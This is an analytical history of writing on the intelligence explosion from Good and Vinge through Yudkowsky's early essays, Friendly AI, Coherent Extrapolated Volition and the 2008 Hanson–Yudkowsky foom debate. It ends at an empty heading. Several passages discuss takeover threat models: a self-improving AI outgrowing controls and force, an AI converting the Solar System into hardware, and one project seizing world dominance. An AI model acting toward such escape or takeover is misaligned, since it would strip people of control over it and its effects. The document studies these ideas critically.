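# LessWrong and the self-published writing on the intelligence explosion, 1996 to 2026

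## The intelligence explosion argument and its first web texts, to 2005

The intelligence explosion is the idea that a machine better than people at designing machines would design better ones in turn, leaving human intelligence far behind. The British statistician I. J. Good named it in 1965. Academic journals published little about it for decades, and the literature developed instead on personal web pages and mailing lists from 1996, then on blogs, and from 2009 on LessWrong, a community site about rationality, which there means forming beliefs by the laws of probability and choosing the actions that best serve one's goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer without a university post, wrote much of this literature. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2000 and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, backed much of the rest.

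These writers published their own work without an outside editor or referee, so both new ideas and mistakes could reach readers the same day. In 1996 Yudkowsky was urging people to bring about superhuman AI as quickly as they could. By 2004 he was warning that such a machine could destroy humanity's future if it had the wrong goals. His views changed publicly, through a series of documents that he revised, replaced and sometimes disowned.

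### Good's argument, premise by premise

Good was working at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory when he wrote *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the paper that later writers went back to. It starts by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good ran the steps of his argument together, but they can be separated as follows.

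1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine. This premise is empirical. Good thought that it would take a better understanding of the human brain, or of human thought, or both.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. This is true more or less by the meaning of the words.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than any person could. This follows from the definition and premise 2.
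4. Some of the machines that it could design would be better than itself. This premise is empirical, and the definition does not supply it: to beat every human engineer is one thing, to beat one's own design another.
5. Each successor can repeat the step, and the gains do not shrink so fast, or cost so much more each time, that the process peters out. This premise is empirical too.
6. There would therefore be an "intelligence explosion", with human intelligence left far behind. This follows from 1, 4 and 5.
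7. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be, as Good put it, "the last invention that man need ever make". He attached a proviso: the machine must be obedient enough to explain to people how they can control it. Whether the proviso holds is again an empirical matter, and one that depends on how people build the machine.

Good favoured building such a machine, and his paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The section on such machines and their value fills about four of the paper's fifty-odd pages, and most of the rest concerns meaning, recall and "cell assemblies", groups of neurons that work together. The explosion itself takes up only a short passage, which may help to explain why specialists left it alone.

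The argument depends most on premise 5. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report he wrote for MIRI many years later, Yudkowsky named the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further a mind improves when it uses its improved abilities to improve itself. He also remarked how little anyone had done to treat Good's thesis formally in the decades since its publication.

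CITP, the technology policy centre at Princeton University, compared the premise with data on its blog, using a graph of computer chess from the 1980s on. The graph plots Elo ratings, a scale on which a player 100 points above another should win 64% of the time. Over more than thirty years the rating of the best programs rose in nearly a straight line, while computing power and the performance of the algorithms both grew exponentially. A self-improving machine might also make only linear gains from exponential inputs.

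The graph is evidence that gains get harder to achieve, but it settles less than it seems to. Every extra 100 points on the Elo scale multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8, so a straight line in rating is an exponential curve in odds, and the conclusion depends on which of the two is taken to measure "intelligence". People also made all the improvements in those decades. No chess program redesigned itself, so the graph doesn't show the feedback from output to input that Good's argument is about.

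### Vinge, and three things that people mean by "Singularity"

The web writers took the word "singularity" from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Singularity*, a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

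His reason for expecting speed differs in detail from Good's. Animals adapt, but mostly no faster than natural selection allows, because each trial has to happen in the real world. Humans can run a "what if" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations at much higher speed would pull away from us as we pulled away from the animals, and it might create still more intelligent minds on a still shorter timescale. The analogy makes the jump easy to picture but does not show that a second jump of the same kind is possible, so it adds no support for premise 5.

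Vinge added a claim about forecasting to the mechanism Good had described: there is a limit on what anyone living before the intelligence explosion can know about what comes after it. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky later quoted the sentence from Vinge's collection *True Names* that had converted him as a teenager, which predicted that history would reach "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied".

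By the end of the 1990s, "singularity" had a third use. In *Re: What is the singularity?*, Yudkowsky (2001) reprinted a letter he had sent to the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, complaining that a columnist had used "Singularity" for the rushing pace of change and the graphs of processing power. The letter traced the word's meaning from a mathematical function that goes to infinity, to the centre of a black hole, to a breakdown in our understanding of the future, and back to infinities. Yudkowsky eventually sorted the uses into three schools, which LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity* lists with a name beside each: accelerating change (the inventor Ray Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good).

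Accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion are easy to confuse, and they support one another less than their shared name suggests. Accelerating change is a claim about smooth exponential curves, and it could hold for a century without any machine becoming smarter than a person. It is hard to reconcile with the event horizon, since a forecaster who trusts the curves past that point is doing what Vinge thought nobody could do. The intelligence explosion does not depend on smooth curves or on Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip). Muehlhauser (2012), writing after he had become head of the Singularity Institute, found the word "Singularity" so loaded that he began by listing claims he was not making, including the continuation of Moore's law. In the early texts that follow, Yudkowsky mostly used "Singularity" to mean the creation of a smarter-than-human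 intelligence.

### Who checks a text, and when

Good published in *Advances in Computers*, an edited series of volumes. Vinge spoke at a symposium, and a magazine then printed his paper. The web writers used other channels, which differ in who sees a text, when they see it, and whether its author can change it later.

| Kind of text | Who checks it | When | Whether it can change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
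| Journal article | An editor and independent specialists (peer review) | Before publication, often over many months | Hardly: the journal prints a correction or a retraction, and the first version stays on record |
| Preprint | The server's moderators, for topic and form | Before posting, usually within days; specialists may comment later | Yes, in numbered versions, with the earlier ones still readable |
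| Self-published text | The author, and whoever the author asks | Whenever they like; other readers only afterwards | Yes, at any time and without notice |
| Forum or mailing-list post | Moderators, for topic and conduct; then the other members | Replies can come within hours | On a web forum, usually yes; an email, no, since every subscriber has a copy |

Print was much slower than the web. According to Good's own note, reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, his paper grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963. He wrote a first draft in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964, and the paper had still not been printed. Yudkowsky also waited years for the one chapter he wrote for an edited book in this period. He finished it in 2002, and four years later the book had still not appeared. By then he no longer thought the chapter's theory was useful for building an AI from scratch.

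Peer review requires somebody competent to read the text, whereas comment after publication depends on a competent reader happening to find it. Web texts could also be lost, because an author can overwrite a page, and the best evidence of its earlier contents may be an email that quotes it. Vinge reduced this risk by letting anyone copy his whole essay for noncommercial purposes, so copies have stayed available on university servers, such as one at Carnegie Mellon.

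### In a hurry: the texts of 1996 to 2000

In November 1996 Yudkowsky, then seventeen, announced two new web pages in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a message to the Extropians, a mailing list for people who hoped to transcend human limits through technology. "Algernon's Law", about raising human intelligence, holds that any simple enhancement of the human mind must be a net disadvantage in evolutionary terms. He told the list that he wanted the other page, "Staring into the Singularity", to impress on readers how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be, and how futile it was to discuss life after the Singularity. That page also offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible.

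The essay's best-known passage is a calculation about computing speed. It assumes that speed doubles every two years, and that researchers need those two years for thinking. If AIs of human ability do the research to improve the computers they run on, their speed doubles after two years, so the next round of thinking takes one year, the one after that six months, then three. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, after which speed is, in theory, infinite. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, produced by Good's feedback loop.

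The sum depends on each doubling taking the same amount of thought as the last. If each instead takes *r* times as much thought as the one before, the waiting times are 2, 2(*r*/2), 2(*r*/2)² years and so on. The total is four years with *r* = 1 and eight with *r* = 1.5. With *r* = 2, every doubling takes two years and there is no explosion. Any chip factories or experiments that do not run faster when their designers think faster would slow progress further, and physical limits would stop the series well short of infinity. The passage shows that an explosion is possible if returns hold up, but gives no reason to think that they do.

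A critic on the Extropians list who signed as Twirlip soon objected that nobody can extrapolate such a curve and assume it will continue, because it might level off at some universal point. Yudkowsky (1996) replied in *Re: Singularity-worship* on 3 December, two weeks after the announcement, and included passages from the first version of the essay. In them he defined smartness by what a mind sees as obvious, what it sees as obvious in retrospect, what it can comprehend and what it can invent. In what he called a Perceptual Transcend, whatever a mind could previously comprehend becomes obvious in retrospect, and whatever it could previously invent becomes obvious. He claimed that a mind one such step beyond ours would take in the whole of human knowledge in a flash, as we take in a picture.

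He thought this "fairly easy to engineer", given enough computing power, and admitted in the same message that he had come up with the idea in about thirty seconds. It is a weak reply to Twirlip, because he describes what a higher plateau would look like from below and assumes that hardware is enough to reach it.

The message's argument about ethics has aged worst. He wrote that "the Powers will be ethical and they won't knock us off", the Powers being superhuman minds. A mind that works by goals, he reasoned, asks what each goal is for. For example, you cross the room to get a tissue, you want the tissue to stop an itch, and you mind the itch because evolution made you that way. Most such chains end in a goal that evolution or upbringing put there without justification. He called a goal that justified itself the Meaning of Life and compared it to a First Cause, because it would not depend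 on the observer. He thought a superhuman mind would question all its goals, and so would either find this one or make finding it a goal.

The argument depends entirely on two steps. The first is that a self-justifying goal exists, and in support he said only that the rest of his reasoning was unpublished. The second is that discovering such a goal would override whatever goals the machine already had, a condition he mentioned only in a subordinate clause. He accepted the implication that if human lives had no objective meaning, he did not, ethically speaking, care whether the Powers ground us up for spare atoms. If a sufficiently intelligent mind would be good without safety measures, they could only get in the way, and he warned that building in anything like Asimov's Laws of Robotics could backfire badly.

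Yudkowsky himself later made the counter-argument. If Gandhi were offered a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he does not want to kill people now and knows that he would after taking it. A mind able to rewrite itself judges every proposed change by the goals it has at the time. It will therefore tend to keep those goals, whatever they are, and the questioning that Yudkowsky had counted on in 1996 does not lead it towards any particular goal.

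Anyone online could read "Staring", and anyone on the list could reply to it. Yudkowsky (2001) was still revising the essay in May 2001, when he released *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*. It also reached readers well beyond the specialists. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, a post on a blog about online communities, quoted the opening lines and admitted to not being sure what they had to do with the subject, whereas a referee would have asked about *r*.

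In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) turned this urgency into a programme, proposing to complete the project by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He set these dates as deadlines and said they were not forecasts. He considered nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, possibly through a war that left nothing alive. He saw AI as the best candidate for a mind powerful enough to prevent this, so he argued that AI had to come first. He planned to build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself, then use the intelligence it gained to redesign itself again. This is recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's premise 5.

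The plan also had a commercial side. An open-source AI architecture would make programming cheaper, companies would adopt it, and an AI industry would grow up around it and do most of the work, much as had happened with the web. He wanted Silicon Valley to support the project and politicians to ignore it, and he was ready to evade regulation of AI research if he could not prevent it. His statement of the plan's goals does not list the AI's own motivation among the dangers. It treats the plan as a success once the seed AI has improved itself enough to decide what to do next.

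He wrote in the document that he claimed "no authority" and believed only that publishing the plan would prove better than not publishing it. According to a later notice at the top, much of the document "has become obsolete" since July 2000.

### A mailing list and an institute

The Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000. The plan had called for a nonprofit with one or two full-time developers at first, which would fund a prototype, take tax-deductible gifts and, with luck, become a favourite cause of Silicon Valley millionaires. The organisation that would later stand for caution about AI was thus founded to bring AI about sooner. Its strategy changed within months, when Yudkowsky added to the plan that a private team might now build the seed AI with fewer resources than he had thought, and that the institute did not currently intend to use open-source development. He attributed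 the change to a better understanding of seed AI, though no outside test supported it.

The discussion moved to mailing lists that Yudkowsky ran himself. *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) opened one for which he approved each subscription. Applicants he did not know had to send something such as their intended first post or a reason why he should be begging them to join. SL4, the list that mattered most in this period, followed in February 2000.

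The name stands for Shock Level 4. Yudkowsky explained in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that the levels measure what no longer shocks a person. Somebody at level 2, for example, can think about exploring the galaxy without being shocked. He noted that most people instead used the scale to measure what fascinated them. A former subscriber recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that the list split off from the Extropians so that its members could talk coherently about the most shocking material, and that artificial general intelligence was the big topic.

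Yudkowsky tightly controlled discussion on the SL4 list. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) described it as a "topic focus" list and expressly not a "free speech" one, and preferred advanced topics to going through the basics again. Discussion on such a list is quick and well informed, but the list also selects for people who have already accepted the basics. The argument was weakest on those basics, namely whether returns hold up and whether minds of this kind are possible soon.

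Moderation did not amount to review either. In March 2000 a subscriber forwarded a *Washington Post* report on Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had warned that self-replicating technologies could bring about something like extinction within two generations. Joy's worry overlapped with the list's concerns, and he asked how anyone could stop the process. Greg A (2000) replied three weeks later in *Re: washington post article*. He was the chief executive of a company called Fact Technologies, and he proposed the kind of technology his company was developing as the answer to human extinction, with a voicemail service as the working example. One exchange cannot represent the whole list, but it shows that a post like this could get through moderation.

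The SL4 mailing list's record outlasted the web pages, and its members cared about keeping it. In 2011, people on LessWrong were still sharing copies of the archive so that links to individual messages would keep working.

### The machine's goals become the problem

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which the institute published less than a year after its founding, shows Yudkowsky's change of mind. It describes at nearly book length how to design an AI that would benefit people. It defines "Friendly AI" as the production of actions that help humans and do not harm them, in any system able to make real-world plans, including systems far beyond the human level. Yudkowsky wrote that success could have arbitrarily large good consequences and failure arbitrarily large bad ones, and that the future of humanity was at stake. Five years earlier he had believed that a machine's good conduct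 would follow from its intelligence, but he now treated it as a design problem that people could get wrong.

Much of the reasoning rules out ways of controlling the AI. A designer must not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because an AI that improves itself will outgrow both. The designer must also assume that the AI can't be held by force. This assumption was "conservative" in the engineer's sense, meaning that no harm follows if it is wrong. The designer can then work only on the AI's goals.

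He then asked what a perfect Friendly AI would do and answered with a parable. On an imaginary planet, which side of the road to drive on is a violent political issue between Dexters and Sinisters. Both factions want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller given the goal of reducing accidents could work out the answer without being told left or right. He concluded that an AI should be designed so that nobody has to tell it what to do in every situation. He also hoped that a truly perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if every one of its programmers had misunderstood what that was. The parable works because the Dexters and Sinisters share a goal. When people disagree about goals, more facts will not necessarily bring them to agree, a problem he had to return to in 2004.

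He raised the best objection in the document's opening chapters himself. Someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and it turns the Solar System into computing hardware, exterminating humanity in the process. He replied that the story frightens us only because everyone in the audience, including the sceptic, knows that this behaviour is unfriendly. People have complicated mental machinery for making such judgements. If a designer could build an AI that fully understood that machinery, the design might not need compromises.

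An AI could predict perfectly that we would call its behaviour monstrous and still keep working on the Riemann Hypothesis, unless its goals somehow refer to our judgement. Yudkowsky knew that the structure of an AI's goals mattered, and he spent most of the document on goal systems, how they can fail without malice, and how an AI might treat its own goals as a fallible copy of what its programmers meant. But he still had some of the confidence of 1996 that a deep enough understanding leads to good behaviour.

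His views on policy had changed less than his theory. He marked regulation and relinquishment (giving up the research) with a minus sign and selective support with a plus. He still wanted people to build the AI, provided the right people did it in the right way.

*Creating Friendly AI* copied several features of scholarly practice, but no reader had the power to reject it. Drafts numbered 0.9 and upwards circulated before the launch on 15 June 2001, and Yudkowsky asked the academic and futurist communities for comments. The text has an abstract, a glossary, a version history and answers to questions that had come up on mailing lists over the years. Two established figures, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, supplied praise that appears at the front.

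Yudkowsky withdrew it all the same, declaring everything he had written up to and including 2002 completely obsolete. His later essay *My Naturalistic Awakening* explains part of the reason. He had compared human intelligence with natural selection and a device from a story he was writing, and had seen that each narrows the future to a small region of what is possible. He called anything that does so an optimisation process. Natural selection produces eyes and wings, but also parasites, with no concern for anybody. If intelligence is defined as the power to steer the future, the definition doesn't specify a direction, so the old argument that the Powers would be ethical loses its basis.

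### Whose goals? "Coherent Extrapolated Volition"

If a machine will not develop good goals on its own, someone has to choose them, and any list a programmer writes will carry that programmer's errors into the far future. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the AI should instead work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that. He presented the proposal as an update to the part of Friendly AI theory that says what the AI is for.

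Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, gives the conditions. Extrapolation means asking what the people now living would want the AI to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could and consider all the arguments, and knew themselves perfectly, with more self-control or a greater ability to change themselves. Their volition is coherent where most of these extrapolated people would predictably want the same things, and the AI acts only to that extent. For example, nearly all of them might want not to be turned into paperclips, but they might still disagree on other matters.

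In June 2004 Yudkowsky explained on the SL4 mailing list how this scheme differs from a benevolent ruler. He said that if the AI works as it should, its existence is transparent. The volition of extrapolated humankind also decides about the AI's own code, so it is not something external that the AI tries to please. It might even choose to replace the AI with something else. He therefore thought of the scheme as an "initial dynamic", the first process to run, whose products could then revise it.

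The proposal answers the question of ends better than the traffic parable does, because it requires people to agree only after ideal reflection. Nobody knows whether they would, and the proposal depends on it. Two people who knew all the facts might still rank liberty and equality differently, and the same person might end up with different wishes depending on the order in which they met the arguments. There is also no way to check the answer, because the only mind that could compute it is the one whose goals are in doubt. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possible failure of human values to converge among the main problems. The other is difficulty, and the article quotes Yudkowsky, who judged that an attempt with ordinary programming skills would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless".

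The institute published the text on its own site, and the closest thing to a review was discussion on SL4. Muehlhauser later objected to its private vocabulary. In the opening paragraph, Yudkowsky wrote that the information was current as of May 2004 and should hold until late June, "when I plan to have an unexpected insight". A bracketed update adds that it actually took two days. According to the LessWrong Wiki, he had conflated two questions, how to start a Friendly AI off and what would make the resulting world a nice place to live, and he considered the text obsolete almost as soon as it was published. He left it online with the joke at the top, and the name stuck to the idea. The later version on Arbital is intended for people who are already extremely confident that they can align an advanced AI with a complicated target.

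## Overcoming Bias and the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, 2006–2008

In November 2006 Yudkowsky joined a new group blog, Overcoming Bias. Its other main author was Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had spent nine years as a computer researcher. Hanson took machine intelligence as seriously as Yudkowsky did but disagreed with him about how it would arrive. Two years later they debated the question in public nearly every day for weeks.

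The blog was about the systematic mistakes people make and how to correct them. According to *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), a notice about the launch, the first contributors included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the blog was part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Hanson said he was able to start blogging partly because he had won tenure the year before. LessWrong's *Overcoming Bias* quotes a list of the usual topics, from cognitive psychology to microeconomics, ending with "even a bit of Artificial Intelligence now and then". In a remark reproduced in *Overcoming Bias dot com = Robin Hanson’s group blog on truth discovery*, Hanson distinguished a "forum", where contributors mainly talk to each other, from a "blog", where they write for readers and share the work, but in late 2008 the two main contributors, Hanson and Yudkowsky,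 mostly talked to each other.

They had already argued briefly that June. The main exchange began on 12 November, with new posts almost daily and comments open to anyone. Carl Shulman, who studied the risks of advanced AI, and the economist James Miller also wrote guest posts. The series fills fifty-five chapters of Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, an ebook from Yudkowsky's institute. "Foom" is a nickname for a hard takeoff, in which an AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within days or months.

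On 18 November, Hanson listed the points on which he and Yudkowsky agreed. Both expected machine intelligence to have an almost unprecedented impact, thought it more likely than not to arrive within a century, and wanted somebody to work on making it friendly. They disagreed about how likely it was that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

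The gap came from three disagreements: whether one project could keep its improvements from spreading to others, whether intelligence rests on a few deep insights or on a large stock of accumulated knowledge, and how well the returns hold up when a mind uses its intelligence to improve itself. The debate settled none of them, though it clarified some smaller points.

### Hanson's case: tools, growth and leaks

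Hanson opened with a thought experiment about a company called UberTool, which makes tools for making tools. Tool A helps improve tool B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A, so all of them keep getting better. Meanwhile, UberTool sells almost nothing. It keeps the best tools for its own toolmakers until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked readers to imagine themselves as venture capitalists and say what would convince them that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

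The next day Hanson gave a real example. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer, had proposed that people use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. His team built a working hypertext system, and in 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and email. It is hard to imagine a better start for a technology that helps to improve itself, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are not enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He asked why, if UberTool was not a reasonable prospect, a small team of AI minds that improves itself and takes over the world should be one.

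Hanson also argued from long-run growth, which he said stays steady for long periods and then switches, with little warning, to a much faster mode. He counted perhaps four such switches: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He argued that if the next switch resembles these, it will take a few years at most, and the economy will then double every week to every month. An economy growing by 4% a year doubles in about eighteen years, so monthly doubling would be roughly two hundred times as fast. Hanson thought farming had sped up growth by a similar amount, two orders of magnitude.

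That forecast is about as dramatic as an intelligence explosion, but in Hanson's version the whole economy accelerates together and no single machine gets far ahead of the rest. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the pattern failed, Hanson put the chance of failure at between a quarter and a half. Four cases, chosen because growth sped up in each, could hardly justify more confidence. Hanson called the transitions "singularities", and Yudkowsky objected that using one word for brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI came very close to assuming the conclusion.

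The stronger part of Hanson's case explains why growth can be fast and still be shared. He listed the factors that decide how far the leader in a race gets ahead. The lead widens when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or when earlier wins make later ones easier. It narrows when information leaks, when competitors use the same standards, and when they buy from one another, since a winner then enriches its suppliers too. Humans got far ahead of chimpanzees because chimpanzees had almost no way to acquire what humans had gained. The first farmers and factory owners had much smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them. Hanson expected AI developers to be more like the factory owners.

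### Yudkowsky's case: what happens when the optimiser changes

Yudkowsky used "optimisation power" to mean a mind's ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. Randomly rearranging a car's parts, for example, would almost never produce something that can carry you. The smaller the share of possible arrangements that would do as well as a given result, the more optimisation it took to find that result. This can be measured in bits, with each extra bit halving the share. A blind search through a trillion samples should find something worth about forty bits, because 2⁴⁰ is roughly a trillion. Yudkowsky did not expect blind chance to produce a thousand bits' worth of working complexity anywhere in the universe.

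He then described the history of life as a history of optimisers. Natural selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a human programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. The optimisers themselves, however, hardly changed over time. The evolution of cats did not make natural selection a better designer, and scientists work with the same brain structures as the first farmers. Progress accelerated because one discovery opened the way to others, not because the process of discovery improved much. Yudkowsky allowed a few exceptions, such as sex, which altered how natural selection works, and science, which altered how people think.

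A self-improving AI would have no such fixed part, because it could improve whatever did the improving, down to the machine code. Yudkowsky therefore thought that Hanson's curves measured the wrong thing, since they recorded what happened while human brains ran at one speed. Moore's law held while humans did the engineering, so progress ought to speed up if the engineers thought a million times faster. He called this kind of reasoning the "weak inside view", which means working from causes and claiming only rough, qualitative results, and only where the support heavily favors one side.

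Yudkowsky's best evidence that a small change in a mind can have huge effects was our own species. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago and, by his figure, share 95% of their genetic material. He made the point in a dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic, who have watched the universe up to the first hominids and wonder what brains with language might do. The Skeptic extrapolates from the record of evolution, finds no precedent for anything fast, and asks why chimpanzees would not do 95% as well. Even the Believer's boldest guess, that brains will one day design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as ten years, is far too cautious.

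The dialogue is a fair warning against extrapolating from the past when the underlying mechanism has changed. It is weaker as evidence about AI, because Yudkowsky wrote both parts knowing the outcome. Someone who believed in another novelty that later failed could have made the same arguments.

Hanson tried to test the theory against the past. If changes to the optimiser matter most, the largest speed-ups should coincide with them. He found that perhaps two of five dramatic events in the fossil record fitted, and he thought it more plausible that farming led to writing than the reverse. Yudkowsky replied that changes to the optimiser are rare, so ordinary innovations fill most of the record, however powerful each change is. He added that better design need not show up as growth. For example, if wolves spend 10% more energy to hunt 20% better, the land may support fewer of them. These are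 good points about biology, but they made the theory harder to check. Hanson answered that he hoped Yudkowsky had other data if the abstractions could not usefully be connected to history.

Much later, a critic identified only as Richard made a related complaint in *3rd discussion*, a set of notes that Yudkowsky had not yet checked. Richard thought Yudkowsky had relied on one very powerful abstraction without allowing for how messy it becomes in contact with the real world. He thought this had led Yudkowsky to predict a jump from low to high ability, with little time in between to learn and prepare.

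### Could one project keep its lead?

Yudkowsky had a good answer to the example of Engelbart, which was that a team like Engelbart's gets nearly all its progress from outside. If it creates 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% gain in its own productivity speeds it up by only 0.5%, which is hard to detect. It cannot progress faster than a world with a thousand times as many brains. An AI that could do more and more of the outside world's intellectual work by itself would gain far more from each improvement, because the improvement would apply to most of the job. Hanson and Yudkowsky thus agreed that UberTool fails, but disagreed about whether an AI project could ever be so self-sufficient.

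Hanson described how he expected the race to go if machine intelligence came through whole-brain emulation, the route he thought most likely, in which engineers scan a person's brain and run a copy of it on a computer. He expected dozens of groups to try once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He could not imagine many different ways of doing it, so he doubted that the winner would be much more than a year ahead. The winner would then have to cut costs, mostly through small improvements, and would find it hard to resist selling emulations as soon as they were cheaper than skilled workers. Rivals would copy what leaked. The leader might become extremely rich, and a leading nation might dominate the world as Britain did after the industrial revolution, but Hanson saw no way for either to take over the world.

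Shulman used this scenario to argue against him. Once emulated engineers cost less than human ones, the leading project can set them to work on better emulations. Computing hardware, rather than the supply of experts, then limits its progress. The project can run one emulated engineer at high speed until it masters a new field, then make as many copies as the hardware allows. Because all the copies start with the same aims, the project also avoids the leaks and quarrels that break up human cartels.

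Hanson saw "a basic economic confusion" here. A project that uses an emulation for its own research gives up the rent that others would have paid for it, so the labour is not as cheap as it looks. Miller added that a rival with good prospects could raise the capital to catch up. Shulman replied that both points depend on secure contracts and property, and that lenders could not force repayment from a firm that had just gone through an intelligence explosion. He also thought that governments would seize the technology long before it reached an open market. Hanson's reasoning is sound where the leader is willing to sell and the law protects the sale, while Shulman's applies where secrecy is worth more than revenue. Neither side estimated which situation was more likely.

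Miller feared a different race, between the American and Chinese militaries. He pictured them in a prisoner's dilemma in which both would prefer that everyone slow down for safety, but each does better by taking chances, whatever the other does. Hanson objected that people who assume they are in a total war help to bring one about.

The same question arose over hand-coded AI, and Hanson called it the key point. In a society with several AIs, why would a discovery by one not soon spread to the others? Yudkowsky had pointed out that a person cannot install an improved algorithm for the cortex, which explains why people would fall behind but not why other AIs would. In 2013, Yudkowsky was still treating whether an intelligence explosion would be local or distributed as a topic for analysis.

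### A few insights or a great deal of knowledge

The best test case for the second disagreement was EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It used rules of thumb such as "investigate extreme cases", and it could apply rules to its own rules, including the ones that did the rewriting. EURISKO designed fleets for a space war game called Traveller and became champion without having played a human before. Its progress then stalled, even though Lenat pruned its rules. EURISKO had not gone foom, although Yudkowsky knew of no more sophisticated self-improving AI.

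Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked insight, by which he meant abstract knowledge that makes many problems easier to solve, as Newton's calculus did. On this view, programmers who understood intelligence deeply enough could gain a sudden advantage over everyone else. Hanson pointed out that Lenat had his own explanation for EURISKO's failure, which had led him to move on to Cyc, a project to enter a vast body of common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Hanson found Lenat's theory plausible and asked what was wrong with it. Yudkowsky answered with the titles of five of his earlier essays.

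Hanson and Yudkowsky were closer on this point than the exchange suggests. Both accepted that a hand-coded AI would need a few big insights and many little ones, and Hanson thought that insights probably follow something like a power law, with a few of very wide scope and many of narrow scope. They disagreed about the proportions, on which they had no data. Engelbart's failure could not settle the dispute because it fitted both accounts. Hanson thought Engelbart's team lacked thousands of small improvements. Yudkowsky thought that most of the labour of thinking happens in parts of the brain that no mouse or text editor can reach, so a tool that seems to help by 20% might help the thinking that matters by only 2%.

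Neither man's 2008 view fits well with what followed. Yudkowsky later conceded that deep learning, in which programs learn from large amounts of data, had scaled and generalised in the 2010s much faster and earlier than the view he had defended against Hanson implied.

### An argument in daily instalments

Blogging let them correct mistakes within days. A referee might have caught the same mistakes, but probably not as quickly. On 16 November Hanson used "unfriendly" for a competitor that severely dominates all the others. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that he used the word for a mind's goals and behaviour, regardless of how powerful it was. Hanson reworded the sentence and added several of Yudkowsky's suggestions to his list. A week later Yudkowsky wrote that economists leave the origin of discoveries to other fields, and he invited correction. Hanson and another commenter pointed him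 to research on endogenous growth, in which economists model innovation as something the economy itself produces. Yudkowsky withdrew the claim in the same thread and went to read the research.

When Yudkowsky had not set out his main argument, Hanson wrote it out as best he could and asked Yudkowsky whether his version was right, a step that few journal articles require.

The fact that he had to do so points to the weakness of arguing this way. Yudkowsky liked to establish his premises one by one before stating his conclusion, while Hanson liked to see the conclusion first so he could tell which premises mattered. By 21 November Hanson was proposing a pause until Yudkowsky felt ready. When Yudkowsky sketched his thesis in a comment, he apologised twice for having been rushed. An editor would have asked for the complete argument before publishing any of it, but the blog's readers spent days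 disputing parts of an argument nobody had yet seen in full.

Long comment threads made matters worse. Hanson told Shulman that his comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants", then complained that in a war of attrition the person who writes most can always boast that his points went unanswered. He asked for a concise summary instead. Shulman had a detailed model of how one project might come to rule the world, but he said a thorough discussion would take a number of posts, so Hanson was being asked to worry about the consequences of a model he could not inspect.

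Yudkowsky's side published the ebook, which put a fixed text of the debate in one place. It has the small faults of a book without an outside editor. It dates Hanson's summary of the foom argument to 10 November, although that post quotes another post from 18 November. The title of Yudkowsky's June essay has "Intelligence Explosion" where its original web address has "singularity", so readers of the ebook cannot see which term he used first.

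### How well do the returns hold up?

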